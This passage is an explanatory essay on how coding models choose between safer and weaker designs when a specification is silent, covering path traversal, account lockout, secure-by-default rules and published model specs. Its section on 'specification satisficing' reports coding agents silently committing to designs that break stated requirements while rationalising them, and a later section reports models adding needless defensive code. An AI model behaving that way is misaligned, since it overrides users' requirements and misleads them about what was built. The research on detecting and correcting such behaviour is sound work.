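# Training coding models to choose the safer design when a specification leaves the choice open

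## What a specification leaves open, and what makes one design safer

Coding models are language models that write programs from a specification, which describes what the program should do. A specification may be a sentence in a chat window, an interface description or a formal document. It usually fixes what the program must do but leaves much of how to do it to whoever writes the code. Several programs can therefore satisfy the same specification and pass the same tests, though some resist attack far better than others. Research on secure code generation studies which of these programs a model writes and whether training can change that choice.

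For example, a web service might store people's documents and return a reference to each file a user uploads. One endpoint (an address that browsers send requests to) accepts a reference and sends back the file. Its entire specification is "return an uploaded file to its owner." Here are two ways to write the endpoint in simplified Python.

```python
# Version A: the reference is the file's name
def download(user, ref):
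    return read_file("/srv/uploads/" + ref)

# Version B: the reference is a random identifier
def download(user, ref):
    record = files.get(ref)
    if record is None or record.owner != user:
        return NOT_FOUND
    path = resolve("/srv/uploads/" + record.stored_name)
    if not path.startswith("/srv/uploads/"):
        return NOT_FOUND
    return read_file(path)
```

Version A joins the user-supplied name to a folder path and opens whatever is there. Version B looks the file up by an identifier, checks that the person asking owns it, resolves the path, and refuses if it leads outside the folder. Both versions pass the tests a developer would probably run: uploading a file, downloading it again and comparing the two, then trying an empty file, a large one, and a reference to a file that does not exist.

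An attacker could send the reference `../../etc/passwd`. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder". Version A builds `/srv/uploads/../../etc/passwd`, which the operating system resolves to `/etc/passwd`, so the attacker can read the machine's list of user accounts. Version B finds no record under that identifier and returns "not found". A second user who guesses that somebody has uploaded `report.pdf` can also get that file from version A, but not from version B.

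The first of these flaws is called path traversal. MITRE's *CWE-22* illustrates it with almost the same program, a social network that keeps each profile in a file and joins the requested user name to a folder path. MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered catalogue of kinds of software flaw. The catalogue held 956 weaknesses at the release of version 5.0 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks path traversal sixth and missing authorization, the flaw that the ownership check removes, fourth. *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*, an alert issued in May 2024 by the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends version B's central idea, a random identifier for each file with the file's details stored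 separately. The agencies counted 55 path traversal flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited.

Many partly repaired programs fall between A and B, and they also pass the ordinary tests. MITRE gives several examples. A filter that deletes only the first `../` from `../../../etc/passwd` leaves two more. A filter that deletes every `../` it finds in one pass through `.../...//` leaves `../`, formed from the remaining characters. A check that the path begins with `/safe_dir/` accepts `/safe_dir/../important.dat`. Version B therefore resolves the path before checking it.

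### Wanted and unwanted behaviour

How to turn a reference into a file is an open choice, meaning that the specification does not settle it and more than one implementation satisfies the specification. A programmer who tests version A against the wording of its specification will find nothing wrong, because the line doesn't mention strangers, parent folders or account lists. One could still object that version A breaks its specification, since most people would read "to its owner" as "and to nobody else".

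Defining a vulnerability raises the same difficulty. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do what its owner would forbid, but owners rarely write down what they would forbid. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a security policy as the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources for a product in operation. It describes this policy as "generally implicit", found in the code or the programmer's assumptions, so a vulnerability may break a rule that nobody has written down.

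A defensively robust design limits the damage when inputs are hostile, callers misbehave or a component fails. Version B addresses all three cases. The lookup makes a hostile string harmless because the string never becomes part of a path. The ownership check stops a legitimate user from getting someone else's file. The service itself chose `stored_name`, so the last check helps only if another part of the system later writes a bad value into the record.

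Ordinary tests miss all this even when they are written carefully. A functional test checks that the program returns the expected output for one chosen input, so a suite of fifty tests checks only fifty inputs. The security requirement is that no input anyone could send will make the program return a file outside the folder or one belonging to another user. Passing fifty tests is very weak evidence of that, especially since the developer picked typical inputs and an attacker looks for untypical ones. Some harm also doesn't show up in the output. A program can return the right answer and still corrupt a database, or take an hour over a request that should need a millisecond.

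*CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds this gap into a benchmark of 119 programming tasks in five languages. Each task has functional tests, security tests, and two kinds of reference solution. The secure solution passes both sets of tests, while the insecure one passes only the functional tests, which proves that functional tests alone cannot distinguish them. One task is to check that a web address belongs to a given domain before redirecting a visitor to it. The insecure solution accepts any host name that ends in `example.com`, including `attack-example.com`. With an extra comparison and a dot, the secure solution accepts only the domain itself or host names that end in `.example.com`. *CWEVAL* also keeps words such as "safe" out of the task descriptions, to imitate a user who knows little about security and does not think to mention it.

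### Three kinds of open choice

In the redirect task, as in the file download, the safer option has almost no downside. Resolving a path and comparing its beginning takes two lines of code and no time that a user would notice. The check may reject good files if an administrator has linked the upload folder to a second disk, but few owners who saw both versions would ask for the weaker one.

Other protections have a real price. Suppose the specification for the same service requires users to log in and contains nothing about how long a login lasts. A short session limits what a thief can do with a stolen laptop or a copied session cookie. It also makes everyone else type passwords all day. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives no single answer. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) tie the limit to how much assurance a service needs about who is logged in:

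| Assurance level | Longest session | Longest idle time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | 30 days | no limit required |
| 2 (high) | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| 3 (very high) | 12 hours | 15 minutes |

Most of these figures are recommendations, but the 12-hour limit is mandatory. The longest permitted session in the table is sixty times the shortest. NIST's *Session Management* warns that constant demands for credentials encourage workarounds, such as storing the secret that was supposed to prove the user's presence, so a limit that is too strict can lose some of the security it was meant to provide. The right figure depends on details that a programmer with a one-line specification doesn't know: the type of device, whether the organisation manages it, where people use it and the nature of the application.

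The choice is hardest when each option guards against a different attack. If a service does nothing after several failed logins, an attacker can keep guessing passwords. MITRE's *CWE-307* lists the absence of a limit as a weakness and describes how, in January 2009, someone guessed a Twitter support worker's password by trying many common words, then used the worker's administrator panel to get into 33 accounts of celebrities and politicians. The entry lists locking the targeted account as a common protection. But MITRE's *CWE-645* lists a lock that triggers too easily as a weakness, because anyone who knows a user's name can then shut that user out. Its example is eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's username. In the last minutes of an auction, a rival could enter three wrong passwords under that name, wait for the lock, and place a bid that the victim couldn't answer.

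Better designs reduce this conflict but don't remove it. NIST limits consecutive failures to 100 for most kinds of login secret, which it says balances the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery once the limit is reached. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. To make it harder for an attacker to lock out the rightful user, a service may also impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, or take into account where the requests come from. A patient attacker with many machines can still guess a few secrets and lock out a few users.

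"Safer" therefore does not rank every pair of designs. Given a fixed list of attacks, let *S(d)* be the set of those that succeed against design *d*. Design *d* is at least as safe as design *e* if *S(d)* ⊆ *S(e)*, that is, if every attack that works against *d* also works against *e*. By this definition, version B is safer than version A, provided the lookup itself is sound. An endpoint that never locks accounts and one that locks them after three failures are not comparable, since each is vulnerable to an attack that fails against the other. A relation that leaves some pairs unranked in this way is called a partial ordering. Ranking the remaining pairs requires weights for how likely and how harmful each attack is, and those differ between an auction site and a bank. The ordering does rank session lengths (shorter is safer, at least until users start working around the limit), but it ignores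 the inconvenience to users. Any score that training uses to rank working programs must include such weights or leave some pairs unranked.

### Silence in formal standards

Telecommunications standards are a good test of whether a careful, detailed specification still leaves choices open, because phones and base stations from different makers have to work together and the standards bodies write at great length. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 36 procedures from six protocols of the 5G mobile network. The standards define the format of each message in a formal notation and describe in English what a receiver should do with it. The study models this behaviour as a machine that moves from state to state as messages arrive. If the text permits exactly one next state, there is no choice to make. If it permits none, there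 is a gap, and if it permits two or more, there is a fork. A conforming implementation is any fixed choice within what the text allows.

Dang and colleagues guided a language model step by step through this scheme and collected 197 candidate gaps and forks. They count 185 as well supported. Two experts independently accepted 145 of these, and a code review showed that two independent implementations, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN, differ in how they handle the other 40. In a separate exercise that pooled findings from three language models, the team tested both implementations and confirmed 60 cases where their behaviour diverged. Nobody knows the total number of gaps, so these figures show that silence is common in formal standards but don't measure how common it is.

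Two of the 60 cases show that "reject anything odd" does not work as a general rule for choosing the safer design. In one, a command to close some of a phone's data sessions names a session that is no longer active. OpenAirInterface skips the stale entry and closes the others. srsRAN rejects the command and drops the phone's entire connection, so an attacker who can insert one false session number can disconnect the phone. Rejecting is safer in the other case, where a message pairs two identifiers in a way that conflicts with an existing pairing. srsRAN returns an error, while OpenAirInterface lets both pairings stand, so messages meant for one phone may reach another.

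Specifications also leave some choices open on purpose. Dang and colleagues gave two leading models whole specifications and let them search in their own way. In 185 of the 530 findings, the models mistook a deliberate freedom for an oversight, for example when the standard left a decision to the network operator. To choose well, a model has to notice that a choice is open, and sometimes also that somebody else should make it.

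### Where a habit of choosing can form

A coding model learns its habits in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large body of writing and code, so it tends to write what programmers commonly write in a given spot. If most public download endpoints look like version A, so will the model's. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate chosen example answers, which can shift the habit if the examples consistently resolve paths and check ownership. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked better, and suits this problem well because a pair can consist of two working programs that differ only in design. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a test suite or a second model scores them, and high-scoring programs become more likely. If the score comes from functional tests alone, a working version A and a working version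 B score the same, so the training doesn't directly favour either. It may favour A indirectly, because B has more parts to get wrong and more attempts at it will fail the tests.

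## The case for choosing the safer design by default

One approach to an open choice is for the model to take the safer design unless somebody has deliberately asked for the other one. Engineers call this kind of protective option a secure default. The reasoning goes back at least to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which lists eight principles for building protection into shared computers. Two of them apply directly to code that a model writes.

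Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a program refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that the designer of a large system will overlook some objects, and a default of refusal protects those too. They add that an error in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon reports, while an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Version B of the download endpoint follows the principle because it returns a file only after finding a record with the right owner. A filter that deletes `../` from a path violates it, because the filter lists what to forbid and an attacker can get past it with any spelling the list misses.

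Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. If the file service could open only files in its upload folder, even version A couldn't return the machine's list of accounts, but it would still return one user's file to another user.

*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) reports that least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and checking every access did not thrive.

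### From design principle to product rule

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote for people who design systems, and governments later applied the same reasoning to the companies that sell them. The main text is CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the agency published in its current form in October 2023 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries. The agencies call a product secure by design if its maker builds it with reasonable protection against attackers getting in, and secure by default if it resists common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge and with no extra steps for the user. They compare these default protections to the seat belts in a new car.

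The agencies' main complaint is about hardening guides, the documents that tell customers which settings to change after installation. Some guides are hard to find, and others are written for readers who know how attackers work. Millions of customers must each do the work, often with few staff, when a small number of manufacturers could do it once. The agencies conclude that relying on such guides "simply doesn't scale". They admit that their approach may raise development costs but expect it to lower maintenance and patching costs later. They also tell manufacturers to set priorities with a threat model, a description of who might attack the product and how.

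The agencies apply these principles to makers of AI models, but mainly to the model itself as a product. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also considers the code a model produces. It proposes that CISA and NIST lead an effort to extend secure-by-design principles to code-generating models. At present, users are mainly responsible for checking generated code, but they differ in how much they will spend on it, and small firms are the worst placed to do it. The report recommends that model developers remove known vulnerable code from training data, test models for security as well as function, and keep watching for unforeseen insecure output during testing and evaluation. These duties apply to companies, and a rule for the model's individual design choices goes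 one step further. SecPI, a fine-tuning method, is an attempt to train such a rule.

Secure defaults are becoming law in Europe. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires hardware and software sold in the EU to have an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". Products must also have a secure-by-default configuration, which the user can restore with a reset, if the manufacturer's risk assessment makes this requirement applicable. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. Automatic security updates must be on by default where applicable, with a clear, easy-to-use opt-out. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

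Most of this is not yet binding. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its design requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them. Since 11 September 2026, however, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms. The first warning is due within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The technical detail is not yet final. The European standards body ETSI began the approval process for 17 supporting standards in August 2026, according to Poireault's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026).

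The Act also excludes a good deal of software, including websites that do not support a product's functions and software that nobody supplies commercially. If the download endpoint belonged to a stand-alone website, the Act would not affect the choice between versions A and B. But the Act would apply if the endpoint served a phone app from the same company and the app could not work without it, and the law would then settle part of what the specification leaves open.

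### What a user's silence means

The argument for this default starts with the claim that most users do not state their security needs. Peng and colleagues left those needs out of their benchmark to represent the ordinary user, a plausible assumption but not one based on a count of real requests. The argument depends more on why users leave security out. They may not care about it, may not have thought of it, or may assume that any competent programmer would handle it. Only users who don't care would be content with version A, and even they might change their minds after seeing the list of accounts appear in a browser.

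Many users don't know enough about security to ask for the protections they need. A person has to know that a file path can lead outside its intended folder before they can ask for a resolved path and an ownership check. CISA and its partners describe small and medium-sized organisations as short of expertise, money and time. Misplaced confidence in AI-written code makes this worse. Ji and colleagues at CSET cite a 2023 survey of 537 technology workers and managers in which 76% rated AI-written code as more secure than human code. People who believe that have little reason to ask for protection. Ji and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure, though other studies found no significant difference. These findings concern early models, and opinions may have changed since.

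Still, some users can state their needs but choose not to. An experienced engineer who asks for a bare endpoint may know that a gateway in front of it already checks ownership. But a large share of users can't state their needs, and a model often can't tell from a one-line request which kind of user it is dealing with.

The best-supported premise is that people notice a missing feature but not a missing protection. If the download button fails, someone complains the same day. If strangers can also download the files, the owner still sees a working button. So a check that wrongly refuses a legitimate user gets reported and fixed, while a missing check can go unnoticed for years.

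Saltzer and Schroeder made this point about access control, and it is weaker for design choices that are less like access control. Some drawbacks of protection are just as hard to notice. Users who tire of logging in may leave without complaining, and a maintainer may spend an afternoon on a check that could never have been triggered. Models do write defensive code that serves no purpose. Such code also goes against the first of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles from 1975, which is to keep the design as simple and small as possible, because reviewers have to find by inspection the errors that normal use will not expose.

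### Comparing the costs

Let *p* be the amount by which the safer design lowers the probability of a successful attack over the program's life, *L* the loss if the attack succeeds, and *C* the extra cost of the safer design. On average, the safer design pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that version B lowers the chance of a leak by 2 percentage points, that a leak costs $50,000, and that B takes $200 of extra work. The expected saving is 2% × $50,000 = $1,000, five times the cost of the extra work. B would still be worth the extra work if the true reduction were much smaller than 2 points, since the break-even point is $200 / $50,000, or 0.4 percentage points.

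Someone might write a script to rename the photos on their own laptop, run it once and delete it. No stranger supplies the script's input. If the chance of an attack is 0.01% and the loss would be $500, the same $200 of work would save an expected 5 cents, so it would be a waste.

A model often does not know whether it is writing a service or a script. Protecting a service gains a net $800 and protecting a script loses about $200, so if the model must treat all requests alike, it should protect everything as long as more than one request in five is for a service. The same threshold applies to the chance that a single script might grow into a service without anybody revisiting the code. A model that can tell the two apart should do so. For example, a request to rename some photos and then delete the script is strong evidence that the code will not become a service. The model should use the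 default only when the user has not supplied such information.

The cost of a safer design is easy to underestimate because writing the code may be the smallest part of it. Suppose a service with 1,000 users starts requiring them to log in daily instead of every 30 days. Each user logs in about 238 more times over a working year, which at 15 seconds per login adds up to nearly 1,000 hours across all users. At $30 an hour, the shorter session costs almost $30,000 a year, even though changing the line of code took only a minute. If the benefit is the same $1,000, the owner should keep the longer session. The expected-cost argument strongly supports protections that users never see, like the path check, but gives much weaker support to those they feel every day.

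A coding model lowers *C* because it can write the extra lines of version B in almost no time. This strengthens the case for the safer design where *C* is mostly programming time, although people still have to read and maintain those lines.

### Other people's losses and repeated habits

In the comparison above, *L* counts everyone's losses, but the person making the request may bear only a few of them. If the service's owner would bear $5,000 of the $50,000 loss, the owner's expected saving is 2% × $5,000 = $100, less than the $200 cost of the work. A well-informed owner who cares only about the company's money would choose version A, and the customers would lose far more than the owner saved. Explaining the risk to the owner doesn't solve this problem, so it is the strongest moral reason for models to choose the safer design without being asked.

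Such cases are common enough that legislators have relied on them. The European Union justifies its Act partly by the costs that insecure products impose on users and society. It adds that attackers can use a minor product to get into a network and then move to other systems, so the victim may have no connection with whoever chose the weak design. The photo script's author bears nearly all of its risk, so the argument from harm to third parties gives a model no reason to overrule the author's decision about it.

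Scale alone doesn't determine whether the safer design is worth its cost. A human programmer with a bad habit writes a few hundred weak programs in a career, while a popular model repeats its habit across an enormous number, but this multiplies the savings and costs of the safer design equally. If a model writes a million endpoints like the one above, the safer design saves $1 billion on average and costs $200 million. Both figures are a million times larger than for one endpoint, so the ratio is still five to one.

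Scale matters for other reasons. The developer pays for a change in training once, however many programs benefit, and CISA and its partners make the same point about manufacturers. Repetition also raises *p*, because an attacker who learns what one model tends to write can try the same trick against every program it has written. For example, Ji and colleagues report a test by the security firm Vulcan Cyber in which ChatGPT recommended at least one non-existent software package in its answers to more than 40 of 201 questions about Node.js and more than 80 of 227 about Python. Some of the invented names recur across different models. An attacker can publish a malicious package under such a name and wait for people to install it.

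That is also the best objection to the position. If every program uses the same safer design, a flaw in it affects them all. Suppose 10,000 services each need an ownership check, and each way of writing it has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If the services use independently written checks, about 100 will be vulnerable. If they all use one check, the average is still 100, but it comes from a 1% chance that all 10,000 are vulnerable at once. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised this problem in 1975, and one of their principles is to minimise the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, partly because such a mechanism has to satisfy every user.

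The objection to a uniform default is weaker than it first seems, because generated code is rarely diverse without one. In the CSET team's own tests of five models in early 2024, the three most common kinds of bug, all memory errors, appeared in the code of all five. Generated code therefore already shares the same weaknesses across models. A default can also require a security property without dictating the code. For example, "check ownership before returning a file" can be implemented in many ways, and a mistake in one implementation need not appear in the others. The objection does show that a developer should test a default much more thoroughly than any single program, because retraining a model changes the programs it writes afterward but doesn't repair those already in use.

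### Options that guard against different attacks

A rule to choose the safer design doesn't help when neither design is safer than the other, as with locking accounts after failed logins. The model then has to estimate the expected loss from each design. Suppose, again with invented figures, that locking accounts on a payroll service prevents a 1% chance of a $50,000 theft, for an expected saving of $500. It also creates a 5% chance that someone maliciously locks out a user at a cost of $1,000, for an expected loss of $50, so the service should lock accounts. On an auction site, a stolen account might cost $2,000, so preventing the same 1% chance of theft saves $20. If there is a 20% chance that a rival locks out a bidder to win a $500 item, the expected loss is $100, and the site should not lock accounts.

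Refusing access in doubtful cases was a safe default in 1975 but often fails now, as Massacci explains in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking of systems that supply information. When such a system refuses a request, the user keeps whatever access they had before, so the refusal does no harm. Refusal can do harm when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The controllers kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection, which shut off the heating. Residents went through a freezing week, and the only fix was to disconnect the controllers by hand and reconnect them behind a firewall. If the software had also refused manual access, as the rule prescribes, residents would have been even colder.

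The EU's Cyber Resilience Act contains the same tension. It lists the confidentiality of data and the availability of essential functions as separate duties, and a strict account lockout can protect confidentiality but reduce availability. In these cases, a coding model should choose based on the program's likely use, or pick a compromise such as waits that grow with each failed login, and tell the user what it assumed.

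### Overriding the default

Defenders of secure defaults would still allow weaker designs, as long as someone chooses them deliberately. CISA and its partners would replace hardening guides with "loosening guides", which list the protections a customer may relax and explain the risk of each change in plain language. The customer's senior executives, who can weigh security against the needs of the business, would make the decision. The European Act similarly allows exceptions through an agreement with a business customer or an opt-out that the user operates.

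For a coding model, this means that an explicit and informed instruction overrides the default, and that the model states what it chose when it had no instruction. After writing version B, it might add that only the uploader can open a file, that removing the owner comparison would let any logged-in user with the link open it, and that people tend to forward links. "Make the links public" is explicit, and it becomes informed once the user has read that note or otherwise shown that they understand the consequence. An explicit and informed instruction should be enough when the risks fall on the user alone. But a user who waives protection for thousands of customers is accepting a risk on their behalf, and it is unclear from the texts behind this position how far a model should comply.

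The notes also have a drawback, since people stop reading warnings that appear every time. CISA's guide mentions this alert fatigue, and also that each new setting gives users more to think about. A model that reported every open choice in a program would make the two or three that matter easy to miss. It should mention the ownership check, because plenty of people want to share files by link, but it needn't mention the path check, because hardly anyone wants a download service to give out the machine's list of accounts.

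## The case for following the request, the codebase and the user's answer

The opposing approach leaves an open choice to the person who asked for the program. The model follows the request, matches the conventions of the project, and asks when a choice matters and neither the request nor the project settles it. The main argument is that the user has information the model lacks. Someone who writes "return an uploaded file to its owner" may know that the service has twelve users on an office network, or that the company will replace the service in March. The user also has to maintain the program afterward, which is easier if it contains only what they asked for.

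An existing project also records many choices people have already made. If every other endpoint calls a shared function named `require_owner`, the new download endpoint should call it too. A model that writes its own ownership check, even a slightly stricter one, leaves the project with two versions of the same rule, and someone who later corrects the shared function may never find the other version. But some conventions are bad, and models do copy flaws from the code around them.

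### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long description of how their models should behave, and both companies give users a great deal of authority. OpenAI's description is called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. If models instead chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level.

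OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks models to use good judgment in situations that instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects two extremes. The first is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases the user did not anticipate. The second is a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the user's judgment with its own. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

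This passage is a reason for the model to tell the user about its choice, whichever design it picks. A model that writes version A of the download endpoint without comment lets the user overlook a serious consequence. If it makes everyone log in daily without saying so, it acts on a decision the user never made. Other parts of the Spec favour secure code more directly. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes following professional norms and doing work people can rely on. Version A does badly by all of these standards.

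*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) allows the same two readings. It tells Anthropic's model, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. If it disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can object but should then fix it the user's way. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But the constitution's list of faults includes asking more questions than a simple task needs, adding excessive warnings, and refusing reasonable requests because of highly unlikely harms.

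The case for secure code comes from what Askell and colleagues call background desiderata, which are standards a user expects but might not mention even when asked about their goals. The constitution's example is staying in the programming language the user already uses. Keeping the machine's account list private fits the description at least as well. The user's authority also covers only matters within their own "life and purview", and Claude should weigh other people's interests, which would include those of customers whose files the service stores. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, including on good coding practice. These rank above general helpfulness, so the company could make secure defaults a rule without changing the constitution.

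The best reading of both documents is probably that a model should add protections nobody would notice and let the user decide on those that change how people use the product. Neither company promises that its models behave this way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI as admitting that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude.

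### Requirements that an agent treats as optional

To follow a request, a model first has to recognise what the request already settles. Wang and Zhang studied one way coding agents fail at this in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026). Coding agents are language models with tools to read a repository, edit files and run programs. An agent sometimes thinks of a design that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough.

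Let *D* be the task description, *r* a requirement in it, and *B* everything the agent takes to be true when it commits to a design, including conclusions of its own. Specification satisficing has three conditions:

1. The agent considers a design that meets *r* under *D*.
2. It commits to another design it has considered, which does not meet *r* under *D*.
3. It accepts that second design because the design does meet *r* under *B*.

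The definition also provides a test for whether a choice is open. The choice is open if both designs meet the requirement under *D*. If one design meets it only when the agent adds a premise, the description already rules that design out.

One of the study's examples comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to add partial conversion, which keeps the fields that convert and records those that fail. A `refine` method would then use new data to fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted. Suppose field `a` has converted to 1 and field `b` has failed. If the new data contains `a = 9` and `b = 2`, the result should be `a = 1` and `b = 2`.

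The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying new data only to failed fields, which is correct. But with that design, a failed field missing from the new data would lose its original error message. The task did not require keeping that message, but to keep it, the agent merged all of the original input with the new data, which can turn `a` into 9. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and it decided that "preserving" meant only that the fields would still be present. The program failed two of its 69 tests. When the researchers got the agent to reconsider, it kept the original input, applied the new data only to failed fields, and passed all 69. The corrected program also kept the error message, so the agent had not needed to break a stated requirement to keep it.

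Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four types. The table shows how many times two models reported each type across 113 tasks, with invented examples for the requirement "return an uploaded file to its owner".

| Reason | Invented example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation: the requirement can mean something else | "Owner" can include anyone who has the link | 36 | 77 |
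| Narrowed scope: some situations it covers will not arise | Nobody will guess another user's file name | 22 | 95 |
| Lowered standard: a weaker version is good enough | Checking that the person has logged in is enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict: another requirement takes priority | The check would slow downloads, and the request also asks for speed | 13 | 23 |

These reports came from 61 of the tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 105 with DeepSeek. They are a loose measure because they include cases where an agent was still undecided. Also, two AI systems did the labelling, and a human checked only the items on which the systems disagreed.

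The researchers' remedy, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. A message that appears to come from the task's maintainers asks for advice on revising the description, including where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and why. The agent doesn't have to admit a mistake, which matters because it has already accepted its own reasons and so sees no mistake to report. The next messages admit the pretence, apologise for it and state that the description stands. They then ask the agent to list the alternatives to each choice it reported and check them against the description before finishing the task.

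On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-Luna's average pass rate over four runs from 44.25% to 50.22%, or about seven more tasks per run. The best of three older methods that have a model review its own work reached 46.24%. The role of adviser seems to matter most. In a single run, SATISFIX passed 49.6% of tasks, but when the researchers asked the same question without the role, it passed only 43.4%, the same as the agent with no help. That gap is only seven tasks, so its exact size is uncertain. The full method also helped two other models on the same benchmark, by about 4 and 6 percentage points.

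DeepSWE tests whether programs work, so the gain may not carry over to how well they resist attack. The same reasoning could still remove a protection that the user asked for. For example, if an agent decides that "owner" can include anyone with the link, it has overruled its user, even if it would describe this as filling a gap.

### Defensive code that hides faults

Adding protections that nobody requested can also make a program worse. Suppose the file service signs each login cookie with a secret key, so that users cannot forge one. Here are two ways to load the key.

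```python
# Version C: carries on without the key file
def signing_key():
    try:
        return read_file("/etc/files/signing.key")
    except Exception:
        return "default-key"

# Version D: stops if the key file is missing
def signing_key():
    return read_file("/etc/files/signing.key")
```

Version C is less safe than version D, although its error handling makes it look more careful. It catches every kind of error and silently supplies a substitute value. If an administrator moves the service to a new machine and forgets the key file, version C starts normally and everyone can log in, but anyone who has seen the source code can forge a cookie for any account. Version D stops with an error that names the missing file, and the administrator copies it over. Both versions would accept an empty key file, so it's worth adding a check to D that stops the program in that case too.

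A program fails safely when it refuses the risky action and alerts somebody who can fix the fault. It hides the failure if it carries on anyway, or if it refuses without recording why. MITRE's catalogue lists both mistakes, with CWE-636 covering programs that fall back to a less secure state when something goes wrong and CWE-390 covering programs that detect an error and do nothing about it.

By this standard, even version B of the download endpoint needs a correction. Its last check fails only if a record holds a bad path, which is a serious fault. But version B then returns the same "not found" as for a mistyped reference, so the owner would never learn of the problem. It should still return "not found" to the requester, but also log an alert.

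Redundant checks can hide faults too. Suppose five functions pass a file record from one to the next, and each returns nothing if it receives nothing. If a bug loses the record, the result is a blank page, with no error to show which function lost it. A single check at the start that raises an error is easier to review and would expose the bug sooner.

Programmers have complained that models write a lot of this code. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X that reinforcement learning seemed to have left models terrified of exceptions, even extremely unlikely ones. In its prompting guide for Claude 4 models, Anthropic warned that Opus 4.5 tended to over-engineer, and offered developers an instruction to leave out error handling for situations that cannot happen and to validate data only where it enters from outside, for example from a user. Under that instruction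 the model should still write the path check, because the reference comes from a stranger, but not the five checks for a missing record. These are observations from people who work with the models, and they don't measure how common the habit is.

A similar dispute predates coding models. In a 1980 specification for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel advised programmers to be conservative in what they do and liberal in what they accept from others. This became known as the robustness principle, and it helped machines running slightly different software communicate. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) explain in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413) that if a receiver quietly accepts malformed messages, the programmer who caused the fault may never learn of it. Other software can come to depend on the faulty behaviour, and new software then has to imitate it. They recommend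 correcting specifications and software as problems appear, and in some cases stopping with an error when a message breaks the rules. Their advice depends on people being able to update the software.

Tolerance can also open a security hole when two programs accept the same bad input but interpret it differently. Suppose a request contains the field `role` twice, first as `reader` and then as `admin`. A gateway that reads the first value lets the request through. The database behind it reads the last value and makes the sender an administrator. The attack would fail if either program rejected the duplicate. A 2017 flaw in the database CouchDB (CVE-2017-12635) worked in much the same way, because two components handled duplicate `roles` fields differently.

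Rejection can also be too strict. In Dang and colleagues' 5G example, rejecting a command because of one stale entry disconnected the phone.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose the request and the codebase both leave a choice open. The model can guess or ask. Let *q* be the chance that its best guess is wrong, *W* the cost of a wrong guess, and *I* the cost of interrupting the user. If the user can give the right answer, asking pays when

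*q* × *W* > *I*.

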